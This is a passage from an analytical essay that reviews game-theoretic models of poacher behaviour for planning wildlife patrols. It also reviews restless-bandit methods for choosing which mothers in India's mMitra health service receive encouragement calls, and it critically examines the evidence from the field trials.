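Before these records came into wide use, the research group behind the guards game built a laboratory version of a park. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid people on Mechanical Turk to play poachers choosing one of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger. The screen showed the chance of meeting a ranger in each cell, and the reward was higher where there were more animals and lower far from the player's starting point. The same people played five rounds over several weeks. After each round, the planner refitted a behavioural model to their choices and changed the patrols. For each combination of model and map, an average of 38 people completed all five rounds.

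SUQR, the weighted-sum model that predicted best at the airport gates, failed in the first round. It gave coverage a positive weight, implying that players were drawn to rangers, but they avoided the most heavily guarded cells. Kar and colleagues proved that the optimal plan under such a model is to guard the same cells every day instead of randomising, which leaves all the others permanently open.

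They repaired it by replacing the true coverage x with a perceived coverage

f(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ).

With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, the values in the paper's worked example, a 25% chance of meeting a ranger feels like 14% to a poacher, and a 60% chance feels like 85%. Prospect theory has the opposite pattern, in which people overweight small chances. After this change, the weight on coverage was negative, as it should be.

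Their full model, SHARP, also gives the attackers a memory. The planner sorts cells by their features (coverage, animals, penalty and distance) and calculates for each kind of cell

A = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures),

averaged over the rounds so far. The utility of a cell is then

û = (1 − dA) · [w₁ · f(x) + w₄ · distance] + (1 + dA) · [w₂ · animals + w₃ · penalty].

If attacks on a kind of cell have mostly succeeded, A is positive, so coverage and distance deter attackers less and the animals attract them more. The factor d grows from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth, because players see few kinds of cell in the early rounds. For a kind that players have not yet seen, SHARP takes A from the five most similar kinds. In the worked example, the utility of a cell where every attack succeeded rises from about −0.3 to a little over 0.8, which roughly triples the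 odds of an attack there.

The players did behave somewhat like this. After a success, 75% chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Part of that gap may come from steady habits, since a player who always picks lightly guarded cells will succeed more often and also repeat similar choices more often.

In the second round, every model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin, the robust plan that ignores behaviour. On one map the planner scored −5.26 with the repaired SUQR, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. SHARP did better than the other models in every round, but in the second its main advantage was that it did not rely on thin data. A bad round matters in a park because it may last for months and lead to more animals being killed. The worst model throughout was a variant of SUQR that gives each attack its own weights. It was the basis of PAWS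 (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a patrol-planning system introduced in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection* (2014).

*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) reports results from the game at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, with wildlife security experts playing the poachers. SHARP again did best. The experts know much more about poaching than online workers do, but their job is to stop it, and they risked nothing by playing. The planner in this game also still saw every attack and whether it had succeeded, which is impossible in a real park.

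### CAPTURE's two layers

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, treated the true attacks as hidden and modelled the poachers and the rangers' searching separately. Write σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The first layer is the probability that poachers attack a cell in a given period:

P(attack) = σ(w₀ + w₁ · attacked last period + w₂ · x + weighted sum of the cell's features).

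The features include animal density, slope, habitat, and distances to roads, water and villages. The second layer is the probability that rangers find the evidence:

P(find, given an attack) = x · σ(v₀ + another weighted sum of the features).

Here x is the probability that rangers patrol the cell. The probability of a find is the product of the two layers. Since nobody knows where the attacks were, the fitting program estimates their locations, fits the weights to that estimate, uses the weights to improve the estimate, and repeats.

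Nguyen and colleagues fitted the model to four years of Queen Elizabeth data at a time and tested it on the fifth. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with a find above a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing scores 0.5. CAPTURE scored about 0.74, while SUQR, the model from the laboratory, scored about 0.57, only a little better than guessing.

The fitted weights are harder to believe. In one season's data, an attack in the previous period multiplied the odds of another by about 70, which is plausible if poachers return to places they know. The weight on patrols was negative in every year from 2009 to 2014, but it ranged from −0.7 to −17.39. At the first value, ten more percentage points of patrol coverage cut the odds of an attack by 7%, and at the second by 82%. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that patrols affected poachers more in some years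 than in others. A simpler explanation is that the data are barely enough to estimate this weight. Coverage lowers attacks in one layer of the model and raises finds in the other, so how the model separates the two effects depends heavily on the formulas.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) examines the attack layer on its own, since planners need its predictions to decide where to send rangers. The layer sometimes predicted an attack with almost 100% probability in 80% of the cells. The paper attributes this to the fitting method, which scores the model on how well it predicts finds. A model that exaggerates attacks can still predict finds well if it understates detection by the same factor, as in the example of the two parks.

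Three attempted repairs all did worse than the original: a simpler detection formula, the previous period's patrols in place of the current ones, and a heavy penalty on cells that are hard to reach.

### INTERCEPT and the elephant snares

Kar and colleagues then replaced formulas derived from quantal response with decision trees. A decision tree sorts cells through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell is within a certain distance of a road, and makes a prediction at the end of each branch. Their system, INTERCEPT, takes a majority vote of five trees. Two of the five also consider whether a cell lies next to several others that an earlier tree marked as likely targets, because crime tends to cluster. Another two are fitted with a smaller penalty for false alarms, since some may be real attacks that the rangers missed.

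The comparison tested 41 models, in 193 variants, on 13 years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cells where rangers found poaching, and recall is the share of cells where rangers found poaching that the model had flagged.

| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cell | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
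| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE with earlier patrols | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The third row matters because a forecaster has data only on past patrols. Without data on current patrols, CAPTURE's precision in 2014 fell from 25% to 8%, which suggests that some of its precision came from data on where the rangers were looking.

INTERCEPT's lead is large, but the test was easier than real forecasting would be. Before scoring, Kar and colleagues removed about 10% of the test data: the cells that matched a training cell in features and patrol level but had a different outcome. They reasoned that any model would fail on those cells, but a park manager would still have to decide whether to patrol them.

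The trees also had practical advantages over CAPTURE, which took about six hours to fit and whose predictions depended on some ten weights at once. A conservation expert could read through the five trees and check whether the rules made sense.

For the field test, Kar and colleagues chose two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where INTERCEPT predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely gone. Rangers patrolled them for a month. They found a poached elephant with its tusks removed, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and one active snare. They made 25 finds in all, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around the same areas.

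The claim that INTERCEPT led to ten times the usual finds comes from this trial, but 19 of the 25 finds were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without trespassing, there were 6 finds against an average of about 2.1, or roughly three times as many. Xu and colleagues called the trial inconclusive because it had no control group. Rangers had rarely patrolled these areas before, so any month of deliberate searching there might have produced more finds than average, even if the areas had been chosen at random.

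A second test in the same park lasted eight months and, unlike the first, included a comparison. Rangers went to 27 areas that a later model had marked as high or low risk. Perrault and colleagues report that the rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas. Xu and colleagues found this test more convincing, but noted that only 9% of the areas were high-risk.

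### From uncertain predictions to a patrol route

INTERCEPT had no separate model of detection. A later method, iWare-E, accounts for missed snares by treating an empty record as more reliable when the rangers walked further. It trains many classifiers on subsets of the same data. The first uses nearly all the records, and each later one leaves out empty records from cells where rangers walked less than a threshold distance, which rises from one classifier to the next. Every classifier uses all the records of snares found, since a find is reliable however short the walk. The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifiers' predictions, and Xu and colleagues chose the weights by testing on held-out data. Across their three parks, the method raised AUC by 0.10 on average.

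They also replaced the decision trees with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process assumes that similar cells have similar risks and gives each prediction a variance, which is large where there are few similar records. In the two Ugandan parks the change made almost no difference to AUC, but in Srepok, where finds are rarest, it raised the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.78. They made the change mainly for the variance. Decision trees can also produce a variance, from the disagreement between trees, but in a test on Murchison Falls it had a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted risk and so added almost no information.

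The patrol planner uses both numbers. Let g(e) be the predicted probability that rangers find poaching in a cell if they walk e kilometres there, and let ν(e) be the uncertainty of that prediction, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The cell is then worth

U(e) = g(e) · (1 − β · ν(e)),

where β runs from 0 (ignore the uncertainty) to 1 (penalise it fully). For instance, take a little-known cell with g = 0.30 and ν = 0.8, and a familiar one with g = 0.22 and ν = 0.2. With β = 0 the little-known cell looks better. With β = 1 it is worth 0.06 and the familiar cell 0.18, and the two are equal at β ≈ 0.41.

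Rangers can move only one cell at a time, so the program searches over routes that start and end at a patrol post. It replaces the curves g and U with straight-line segments, as in the prospect theory planner for the airport gates, and the result is again a mixed-integer linear program.

Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. They obtained this figure by comparing the plan for a given β with the plan for β = 0, scoring both by the formula for U with the given β. The first plan maximises that score, so apart from approximation error it could not have scored lower. The 30% is a difference in the model's score and does not come from finding more snares in a park. The CAPTURE study's comparison of patrol plans had the same problem, because it assumed that poachers behave as CAPTURE predicts.

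Over time, penalising uncertainty also leaves gaps in the records, because rangers keep going to the places they already know. Xu and colleagues mention using the variance in the opposite way, by sending some patrols to uncertain areas to learn about them.

### Three risk classes in Uganda and Cambodia

The next field tests compared areas of high, medium and low predicted risk. Xu and colleagues chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and didn't tell the rangers each area's risk class. The table gives the number of cells with poaching out of the number patrolled.

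| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The predicted order of risk held in all four trials, and the differences are statistically significant in both parks. The Ugandan result is weaker than it looks because rangers in Murchison Falls searched the high-risk cells more. They walked about 5.0 kilometres in each high-risk cell, compared with 2.1 in each medium-risk cell and 2.5 in each low-risk cell. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 cells at high risk, 10.4 at medium and 5.2 at low. This measure is biased against the high-risk cells, because a second snare in the same cell doesn't count. But unequal searching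 could still explain a good part of the difference between high and medium risk.

Srepok provides much better evidence. In the first trial there, rangers covered similar distances per cell in all three risk classes, and the rates per 100 kilometres were 13.5, 4.5 and zero. A park manager could reasonably have used those predictions to move patrols away from the low-risk blocks.

The Srepok rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This comparison has the same weakness as the INTERCEPT trial, because it sets a month of special effort against an average. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016.

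All of these trials tested predictions. None compared the patrol planner's routes with the routes rangers would have chosen for themselves.

### When the patrols move

A model that is good at finding existing poaching can still be poor at predicting how poachers will respond to new patrols. The high-risk areas in the field tests were places that rangers had seldom visited, which may be part of why poachers used them. If rangers now patrol there every month, the poachers may give up or set their snares in the next valley. This is another example of policy dependence, with the added difficulty that the planner learns about the new behaviour only where the new patrols go.

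The PAWS patrol planner described by Xu and colleagues cannot represent poachers moving to the next valley. It assigns one poacher to each cell, and that poacher either attacks the cell or does nothing. The predictive model accounts for earlier patrols in the same cell, but not in neighbouring cells.

Its objective is also a problem, because rangers score a point for each attack they detect and nothing for each attack they deter. Suppose poachers set ten snares under light patrols and rangers find three, while under heavy patrols poachers set four and rangers find two. Light patrols score higher, so the planner selects them, although they leave seven snares in the ground instead of two.

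How much patrols deter poachers was still an open question in 2020. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) cites a survey in which Ugandan villagers named more law enforcement as the thing most likely to keep them from poaching. Survey answers are weak evidence, and the same paper reports that a study by Dancer found a deterrent effect at only one of four sites, where the correlation was weak. The paper also explains that deterrence is hard to measure because current patrols change how much rangers find, so an analyst has to separate their effect from that of past patrols.

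*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) used records from Queen Elizabeth National Park to estimate how the likelihood of poaching changed with past patrols, allowing each cell of the park to differ in its attractiveness to poachers. More past patrolling in a cell was associated with less poaching there, in every dataset and over every time interval tested. Poaching was higher where neighbouring cells had been patrolled more, which the paper interprets as displacement.

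Both findings are plausible, but the patrols were not assigned at random, so each could have another explanation. Rangers who clear a cell of snares leave fewer old ones to find next time, which can look like deterrence even if the poachers haven't changed their habits. Rangers may also patrol an area because poaching is spreading through it, which can look like displacement. A planner also needs to know how large the two effects are relative to each other. Displacement hardly matters if one in ten deterred poachers moves to a neighbouring cell, but if nine in ten do, the patrol mostly moves the poaching there.

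An experiment could do better by rotating patrols at random among blocks, then searching those blocks and their neighbours with equal effort. The Srepok trial matched search effort and used rangers who didn't know the risk classes, but it compared places rather than patrol levels.

### Diffusion models of poachers

The 2021 paper also planned patrols that allow for errors in the behavioural model. It used a linear model of poachers with a range for each uncertain quantity, and chose patrols to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result the planner could have achieved knowing the true values.

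*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces the linear model with a diffusion model, the kind of AI system behind many image generators. The model is trained on maps of how many snares rangers found in each cell. Training adds random noise to these maps in small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by last month's patrols, the terrain and the distance to the park boundary. This produces one plausible map of snares, and repeating the process produces many. Unlike separate forecasts for each cell, these maps can show which cells poachers tend to use together.

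The planner then assumes that the model is somewhat wrong. If p is the model's distribution over snare maps s, and π is a randomised choice of patrols x, the planner solves

max over π, min over τ: expected value of u(x, s), with KL(τ ‖ p) ≤ ρ,

where u(x, s) is the planner's payoff and τ is the true distribution of snares. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far τ is from p. With ρ = 0 the planner trusts the model completely, and as ρ grows the plan comes closer to maximin. For a fixed π, the worst case has the form

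τ(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(−U(π, s) / α),

where U(π, s) is the average payoff of the patrols against map s, and α depends on ρ. Maps on which the patrols do badly become more likely, but maps that the model considers impossible stay impossible. This makes the plan less pessimistic than maximin.

The algorithm builds two lists, one of patrol plans and one of worst-case distributions. At each step it finds the best mixture of the patrol plans on its list, adds the distribution under which this mixture performs worst, and adds the patrol plan that performs best against the distributions found so far. The paper proves that, with enough steps and samples, the result is very likely to be close to the best robust plan.

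The diffusion model improved forecasts only slightly. On real poaching data, its mean squared error was 23.46, compared with 24.21 for a Gaussian process and 24.40 for linear regression, a reduction of 3% to 4%. But mean squared error measures only the accuracy of the average forecast, and the diffusion model is meant to predict the whole range of outcomes. A better test would check how often the real snare maps fell within the predicted range.

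The model's predictions depend on last month's patrols but not on the ones the planner is choosing now. Within a single month this may be realistic, because poachers need time to notice a change. Over a year, the planned patrols would change the behaviour being forecast. The formula allows for this only through ρ, which someone has to set without knowing how far poachers will move.

These methods could come into ordinary use through SMART, the software that rangers in more than 800 protected areas use to record their patrols. In 2019 Xu and colleagues expected PAWS to become part of SMART within a year, and in 2020 Perrault and colleagues described the integration as under way. Many fewer protected areas had tested PAWS on the ground than used SMART.

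## Health workers' calls to mothers in India

mMitra is a telephone health service in India run by the non-profit ARMMAN. Each week it sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded message of a minute or two, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby, until the child is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Unlike airport attackers and poachers, they are not working against the planner. They signed up for the messages, but many stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months.

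ARMMAN's health workers telephone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out practical problems, such as messages that arrive at a bad time or in the wrong language. There are far too few workers to call everyone. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that enrolled about 20,000 women a month and could make 1,000 of these calls a week. The SAHELI system, named after the Hindi word for a female friend, draws up the weekly list of women to call. The project ran from 2020 to 2025 and served more than 350,000 mothers, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026).

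In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) first trained models on the call records of over 300,000 women to predict who would stop listening. Such a model can flag many more women than the health workers have time to call, and it doesn't estimate how a call would affect each of them. The team therefore switched to modelling how a woman's listening changes with and without a call.

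### Two states and four probabilities

In SAHELI's model, a woman is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Otherwise she is not engaged. The health workers either call her that week or don't. The model consists of the probability that she will be engaged next week in each of the four cases:

| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Not engaged this week | p₀ | c₀ |
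| Engaged this week | p₁ | c₁ |

In the planner's problem, θ consists of only these four numbers. The model is purely statistical. It describes how often women with similar records have started or stopped listening, and leaves out their reasons. It has no utility, rationality parameter or reference point.

A new participant has no record, so the planner has to predict her four numbers from what she told ARMMAN when she registered, such as her age, education, income, language, number of children and who owns the phone. Data on calls are especially scarce, so for the first version, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how they moved between the two states in weeks without a call. It then pooled the records within each cluster to estimate the effect of a call, and trained a program to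 place new women in a cluster from their registration data. A few clusters still had no calls on record for some states, so the team filled those gaps with a rule of thumb.

### The restless bandit and the Whittle index

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, and a multi-armed bandit problem is a choice of which machines to play. In a restless bandit, the machines can change even when nobody is playing them. Here each woman corresponds to a machine and calling her corresponds to playing it, because she may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls.

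The best plan is very hard to compute because the women share a limited number of calls. Each of the 7,668 women can be in one of two states, so there are 2⁷⁶⁶⁸ combinations to plan for. In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut for this kind of problem. Applied here, it considers each woman separately and assigns a value to calling her.

Suppose the planner can call the woman in any week. It earns one point for every week in which she is engaged, plus w points for every week without a call. If w is zero, the planner should call whenever a call helps at all, and if w is very large, it should never call. The Whittle index of her current state is the value of w in between at which calling her this week and not calling her are equally good. A program can find it by trying a value, checking which action is better, and repeatedly halving the range that remains. At the start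 of each week, the system ranks all the women by their current index, and the health workers call as many as they can from the top.

The index has a simple meaning in this model. If a woman is engaged this week, her chance of being engaged next week is higher by p₁ − p₀ than if she weren't, the week after by (p₁ − p₀)², and so on. An extra week of engagement is therefore worth 1 / (1 − p₁ + p₀) weeks in total. A call to a woman who isn't engaged raises her chance for next week by c₀ − p₀, so its value in extra weeks of engagement is

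(c₀ − p₀) / (1 − p₁ + p₀).

This figure is the Whittle index if later weeks count as much as earlier ones and a call is worth more when the mother isn't engaged than when she is. SAHELI's planners discounted later weeks, which lowers the index.

### Whom a call helps

Take three imaginary women, none of whom listened this week.

| | Listens next week without a call | Listens next week with a call | Continues from one week to the next | Extra weeks from a call |
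|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2% | 5% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Lata | 10% | 40% | 90% | 1.50 |
| Rekha | 50% | 85% | 60% | 0.39 |

A planner who calls the woman most likely to be lost picks Meena. She will take 50 weeks on average to listen again without a call, and a call hardly changes that, perhaps because ARMMAN has the wrong number for her. A planner who looks only at next week picks Rekha, since a call raises her chance of listening by 35 percentage points and Lata's by only 30. But Rekha would probably have come back on her own within a week or two, and she soon lapses again. Lata seldom returns without a call and tends to keep listening once she is back, so a call to her adds an average of 0.30 / (1 − 0.90 + 0.10) = 1.5 weeks of listening, almost four times as much as a call to Rekha.

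Mate and colleagues simulated populations that mixed women who rarely return without help with women who return by themselves. Choosing whom to call based only on the next week did worse than choosing at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout. They designed this example to make the short-sighted rule perform badly, but it is somewhat relevant to the real service because 48% of the women in their trial had less than a 20% chance of returning unaided in any week.

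Whittle's shortcut comes close to the best possible plan for very large groups, under certain conditions. Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, point out that these conditions are hard to check and the guarantee may not carry over to programmes of realistic size. The inputs seem a bigger worry. The ranking depends on c₀ − p₀, which nobody can observe for an individual woman, because in any week she either gets a call or doesn't. If a call really raised Lata's chance to 12% rather than 40%, her index would be 0.1 and Rekha should have had the call.

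### Training the predictor on the calls it leads to

In the original two-stage approach, a predictor learns to estimate the four probabilities as accurately as possible, and the planner then computes the Whittle indices from its estimates. But accurate estimates don't always produce the best list of calls. Suppose one call is left, and it would gain one woman 0.30 weeks or her neighbour 0.25. With estimates of 0.27 and 0.28, which are nearly right, the planner would call the neighbour. It would correctly call the first woman with estimates of 0.60 and 0.10, even though they are much less accurate.

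Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains how to do this for the Whittle index. A neural network predicts each woman's four probabilities from her registration data, and the program computes her index from them. The program then gives women with a higher index a higher chance of a call. A strict cutoff would not work for training, because a tiny change in the predictions usually leaves the list of women to call unchanged, which gives no indication of how to adjust the network.

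The next step is to estimate how much listening this policy would have produced among past participants, whose calls followed some other policy. The program does this by reweighting their records. If the old policy gave a woman a 10% chance of a call and the new one would give her 30%, a record in which she got the call counts three times. Finally, the program works backwards through the whole chain to adjust the network's weights:

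change in listening per change in weights = (listening per policy) × (policy per index) × (index per probabilities) × (probabilities per weights),

where each bracket is the derivative of the first quantity with respect to the second. Reweighting has a cost when calls are rare, because a handful of records can end up dominating the estimate.

### The trial with 23,003 women

Mate and colleagues ran the first trial in 2021, before the team adopted decision-focused learning in the field. They divided 23,003 women at random into three groups. In one group, ARMMAN made no calls beyond those the women requested. In each of the other two, health workers called about 225 women a week for seven weeks. These women were selected by Whittle index in one group and by order of enrolment in the other. The health workers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

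The trial counted engagement drops relative to the week before it began. Each week's count was the number of women who had been engaged in that earlier week but no longer were, minus the number who had not been engaged then but now were.

| Group | Engaged at the start | Engagement drops over seven weeks | Compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 3,661 | 1,944 | |
| Calls in rotation | 3,647 | 1,843 | 5% fewer (p = 0.740) |
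| Calls by Whittle index | 3,571 | 1,322 | 32% fewer (p = 0.044) |

The comparison between the two calling methods tests the algorithm itself, since both groups had the same number of calls. The Whittle group had 28% fewer drops than the rotation group (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues counted this as significant at the 10% level, but it does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

The percentages also make the effect sound larger than it was. The 622 prevented drops amount to 0.08 weeks of listening per woman in the group, or about 0.4 weeks per call.

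A more serious problem is that the Whittle group started with 90 fewer engaged women than the group without calls. If the two groups had listened equally for the next seven weeks, the Whittle group would have recorded 90 × 7 = 630 fewer drops just because it started lower. The reported difference was 622. Calculated from the published counts, total listening over the seven weeks was almost identical in all three groups, at 23,675 to 23,686 weeks each.

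Mate and colleagues counted drops because the groups had started slightly unequal. This correction is right only if the gap of 90 women would have lasted without any calls. Part of the gap would probably have closed anyway, because it had arisen by chance and many women listen one week and not the next. Their statistical test adjusted for registration data but not for the starting state. The calls may well have helped, but the 32% figure is probably too high.

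Mate and colleagues also report that 31% of the unengaged women who got a call in the first week of the Whittle plan were engaged by week seven, compared with 14% under rotation. The comparison is inconclusive because the algorithm was designed to pick women with good prospects, some of whom would have come back anyway.

### The trial with 9,000 women

In the next trial, reported in *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues avoided the unequal start by matching three groups of 3,000 women on starting state as well as registration data. One group received no calls. The other two each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, one under the two-stage method and the other under decision-focused learning. The researchers followed all three groups for another four weeks.

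The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 of these, or 31% (p = 0.024), and the two-stage method prevented 181, or 10% (p = 0.48). This is better evidence than the first trial gave that well-chosen calls keep women listening. The evidence that decision-focused learning beats the two-stage method is weaker, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the two effects are similar. The published regression figures imply that a direct test of the difference in drops would give a p-value somewhat above 0.1.

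The study directly compares how much the two methods changed listening time. Women in the decision-focused group listened to about 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before it, compared with about 7 seconds more in the two-stage group, a significant difference. But women whose listening is unusually low tend to recover somewhat even without a call, so the result may partly reflect whom each method picked and when.

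As the theory predicts, the decision-focused model was less accurate overall, with an average error of 0.31 in the four probabilities, compared with 0.25 for the two-stage model. For the women who most deserved a call, its error was slightly smaller than the two-stage model's (0.35 against 0.37), and 41% of its choices were on the list of best choices, compared with 22% for the two-stage model. The researchers estimated the "true" probabilities behind these figures from the women's listening during the trial. Since no woman had more than one call, those records contain very little information about how a call affects any individual woman.

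Boehmer, Nair and colleagues later reanalysed this trial in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024). The original p-values were not guaranteed to be valid, because standard tests assume that the women's results are independent, and here one woman's chance of a call depended on who else was in her group. Comparing whole groups also adds noise from the women who never got a call. Boehmer and colleagues instead ran the algorithm on the control group too, as though there were calls to give out, and compared the women who got calls with the control women who would have got them. In simulations based on ARMMAN's data, this made the confidence interval about a third as wide.

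Over the trial's ten weeks, Boehmer and colleagues could not establish any average benefit from the two-stage calls, and for decision-focused learning the lower end of the interval was about zero. The results were much clearer for early calls. Under decision-focused learning, women called in the first week listened significantly more than their counterparts, as did the groups called within the first two, three, four or five weeks. After six weeks the health workers had called 60% of the group, so the later calls went to women whom the algorithm expected to benefit less. The effects also seemed to last, since they were still there when the follow-up was extended to 25 weeks. Boehmer and colleagues chose to look at early calls after the trial, but the pattern is what one would expect if the ranking works.

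### From listening to health

ARMMAN wants women to listen because it hopes that they will then look after themselves and their babies better. A first survey did not establish that they do. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, enrolled 60,464 women and found that a call led to about 7 more seconds of listening per message over the next 12 messages, a clearly significant gain. Their main comparison of survey scores included only the 218 called women whose listening had risen relative to others after the call, each matched to a woman in the control group. This favours the calls, because it drops women who did badly from the called group but not from the control group. Even so, the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

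The follow-up is Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*. The researchers divided 34,453 women, in three cohorts by month of registration, into a group eligible for calls and a control group, and used decision-focused learning to choose whom to call. Interviewers who did not know the groups later surveyed 701 women who had received a call and 850 control women whom the algorithm would have selected. The study concludes that the calls led to significant improvements in health behaviour, and singles out three results:

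| Survey question | Control | Called | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 77% | 84% | 0.008 |

The survey had 23 questions, and the published tables give 22 p-values. Only those for calcium and birth weight are below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, 22 tests would still produce two or more p-values below 0.05 about 30% of the time. The standard correction for 22 tests requires a p-value below 0.0023, and none of them is close to that. The iron result isn't significant even without a correction. Its p-value is about the same as the one for feeding the baby at night (0.103), where the control group did better.

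The birth weight result is also not a valid measure of what mothers knew about their babies, although the study treats it as one. The scoring gave credit only for answers of 2.5 kilograms or more, so a mother who correctly remembered 2.3 kilograms scored zero. When interviewers asked the women whether they knew the weight, 99% in both groups said yes. The difference in scores may mean that the women who got calls had heavier babies. That could matter more than what they remembered, but it could also mean the two groups differed from the beginning.

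One reason to suspect such a difference is that the researchers surveyed only from the women who had answered a health worker's call, while the control group had no such filter. Health workers tried to call 4,495 women and reached 3,469. Women who answer may be more likely to have their own phone, free time or an interest in health advice. Suppose that, with no calls at all, 27% of the women who would answer take calcium and 15% of the others do. The control group would then average 24% and the called group 27%, and this 3-point difference would be nearly half of the observed gap. The bias is probably smaller, because everyone in the final comparison had answered the survey call. It would have been safer to compare everyone the algorithm selected, whether or not they picked up. That dilutes the measured effect, but the researchers could have corrected this by dividing it by 0.77, the share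 of women who answered.

They tried to make the groups comparable by pairing each called woman with a control woman who had nearly the same Whittle index, and cited Boehmer and colleagues in support. But that paper validated a comparison between all the women selected on each side, before anyone had failed to answer. The index also measures how much a call should help a woman, and very different women can have the same index. Lata's is 1.5, and without calls she would listen in about half of all weeks in the long run. Another woman might have a 2% chance of returning and a 92% chance of continuing. If a call raises her chance of returning by 15 percentage points, her index is also 1.5, but without calls she would listen in only a fifth of all weeks.

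The three results in the table also leave out the third cohort, which had 12,582 of the 34,453 women and showed no significant difference. The researchers explain that women in this cohort already listened more, so they had less to learn from extra listening. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the data. Together, the trials give fairly good evidence that the calls increase listening, and much weaker evidence that they change what women do about their health.

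### What two states leave out

The two-state model does not distinguish a woman who has lost interest from one whose husband takes the phone to work. Encouragement might bring back the first, while the second needs her messages at another hour. The deployed system had to handle some hidden causes outside the model. Verma, Singh and colleagues found groups whose listening suddenly collapsed or jumped, traced this to events such as network outages, and removed those groups from the training data. They also stopped considering women who had not listened to anything for six weeks, because many of those numbers were wrong or out of service. This rule saves calls, but it may also exclude some of the women who have most completely lost touch with the service.

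Call timing matters a great deal in Kilkari, a much larger government programme that ARMMAN also runs. Lalan, Verma and colleagues report in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* that about 23% of women never picked up, despite as many as nine attempts to deliver a message. They name shared phones, working hours and household chores as likely obstacles. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) describe a field trial with about 6,500 Kilkari participants that used an algorithm to learn when each mother tends to answer. Mothers picked up significantly more often than under the usual random timing, and no health worker had to call them.

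The model also assumes that only the current week matters, so a woman who missed one message has the same prospects as a similar woman who missed six in a row. Danassis and colleagues tested this on ARMMAN's records. Compared with a model that used only the last week, one that used two weeks fitted about 10% better, and one that used seven fitted up to 23% better. Part of this gain is automatic, because seven weeks of history allow 128 patterns instead of two and the researchers measured the fit on the same data they used to fit the models. They also pooled all the women. If some are steady listeners and others aren't, a long history helps to tell them apart even if each woman's own behaviour depends only on last week. The longer history is useful to a planner in either case.

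Danassis and colleagues replaced the four probabilities with a forecast from the woman's recent history. Their method predicts how many weeks she will keep listening if she gets one call now and how many if she gets none, and ranks women by the ratio of the two. In a simulation based on the records of 2,252 women, it prevented 91% more engagement drops than the Whittle index. A drawback of using the ratio is that a woman whose listening would increase from one week to three with a call ranks above a woman whose listening would increase from ten to twenty.

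Neither method can predict whether calls become less effective when repeated. In the two-state model, a fifth call works exactly as well as the first. ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening had not changed, so the 2021 trial imposed a waiting period between calls, and the 2024 study allowed each woman only one. These limits keep the planner from relying on predictions that would probably be wrong, but they also leave almost no data on second calls. Without a psychological model of the person, of the kind researchers have tried for physical therapy patients, the planner has no basis for predicting the effect of a second call. If ARMMAN hired enough health workers to call everyone twice, it would have to run another trial to find out whether the second round was worthwhile.

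## Helping a patient keep up physical therapy

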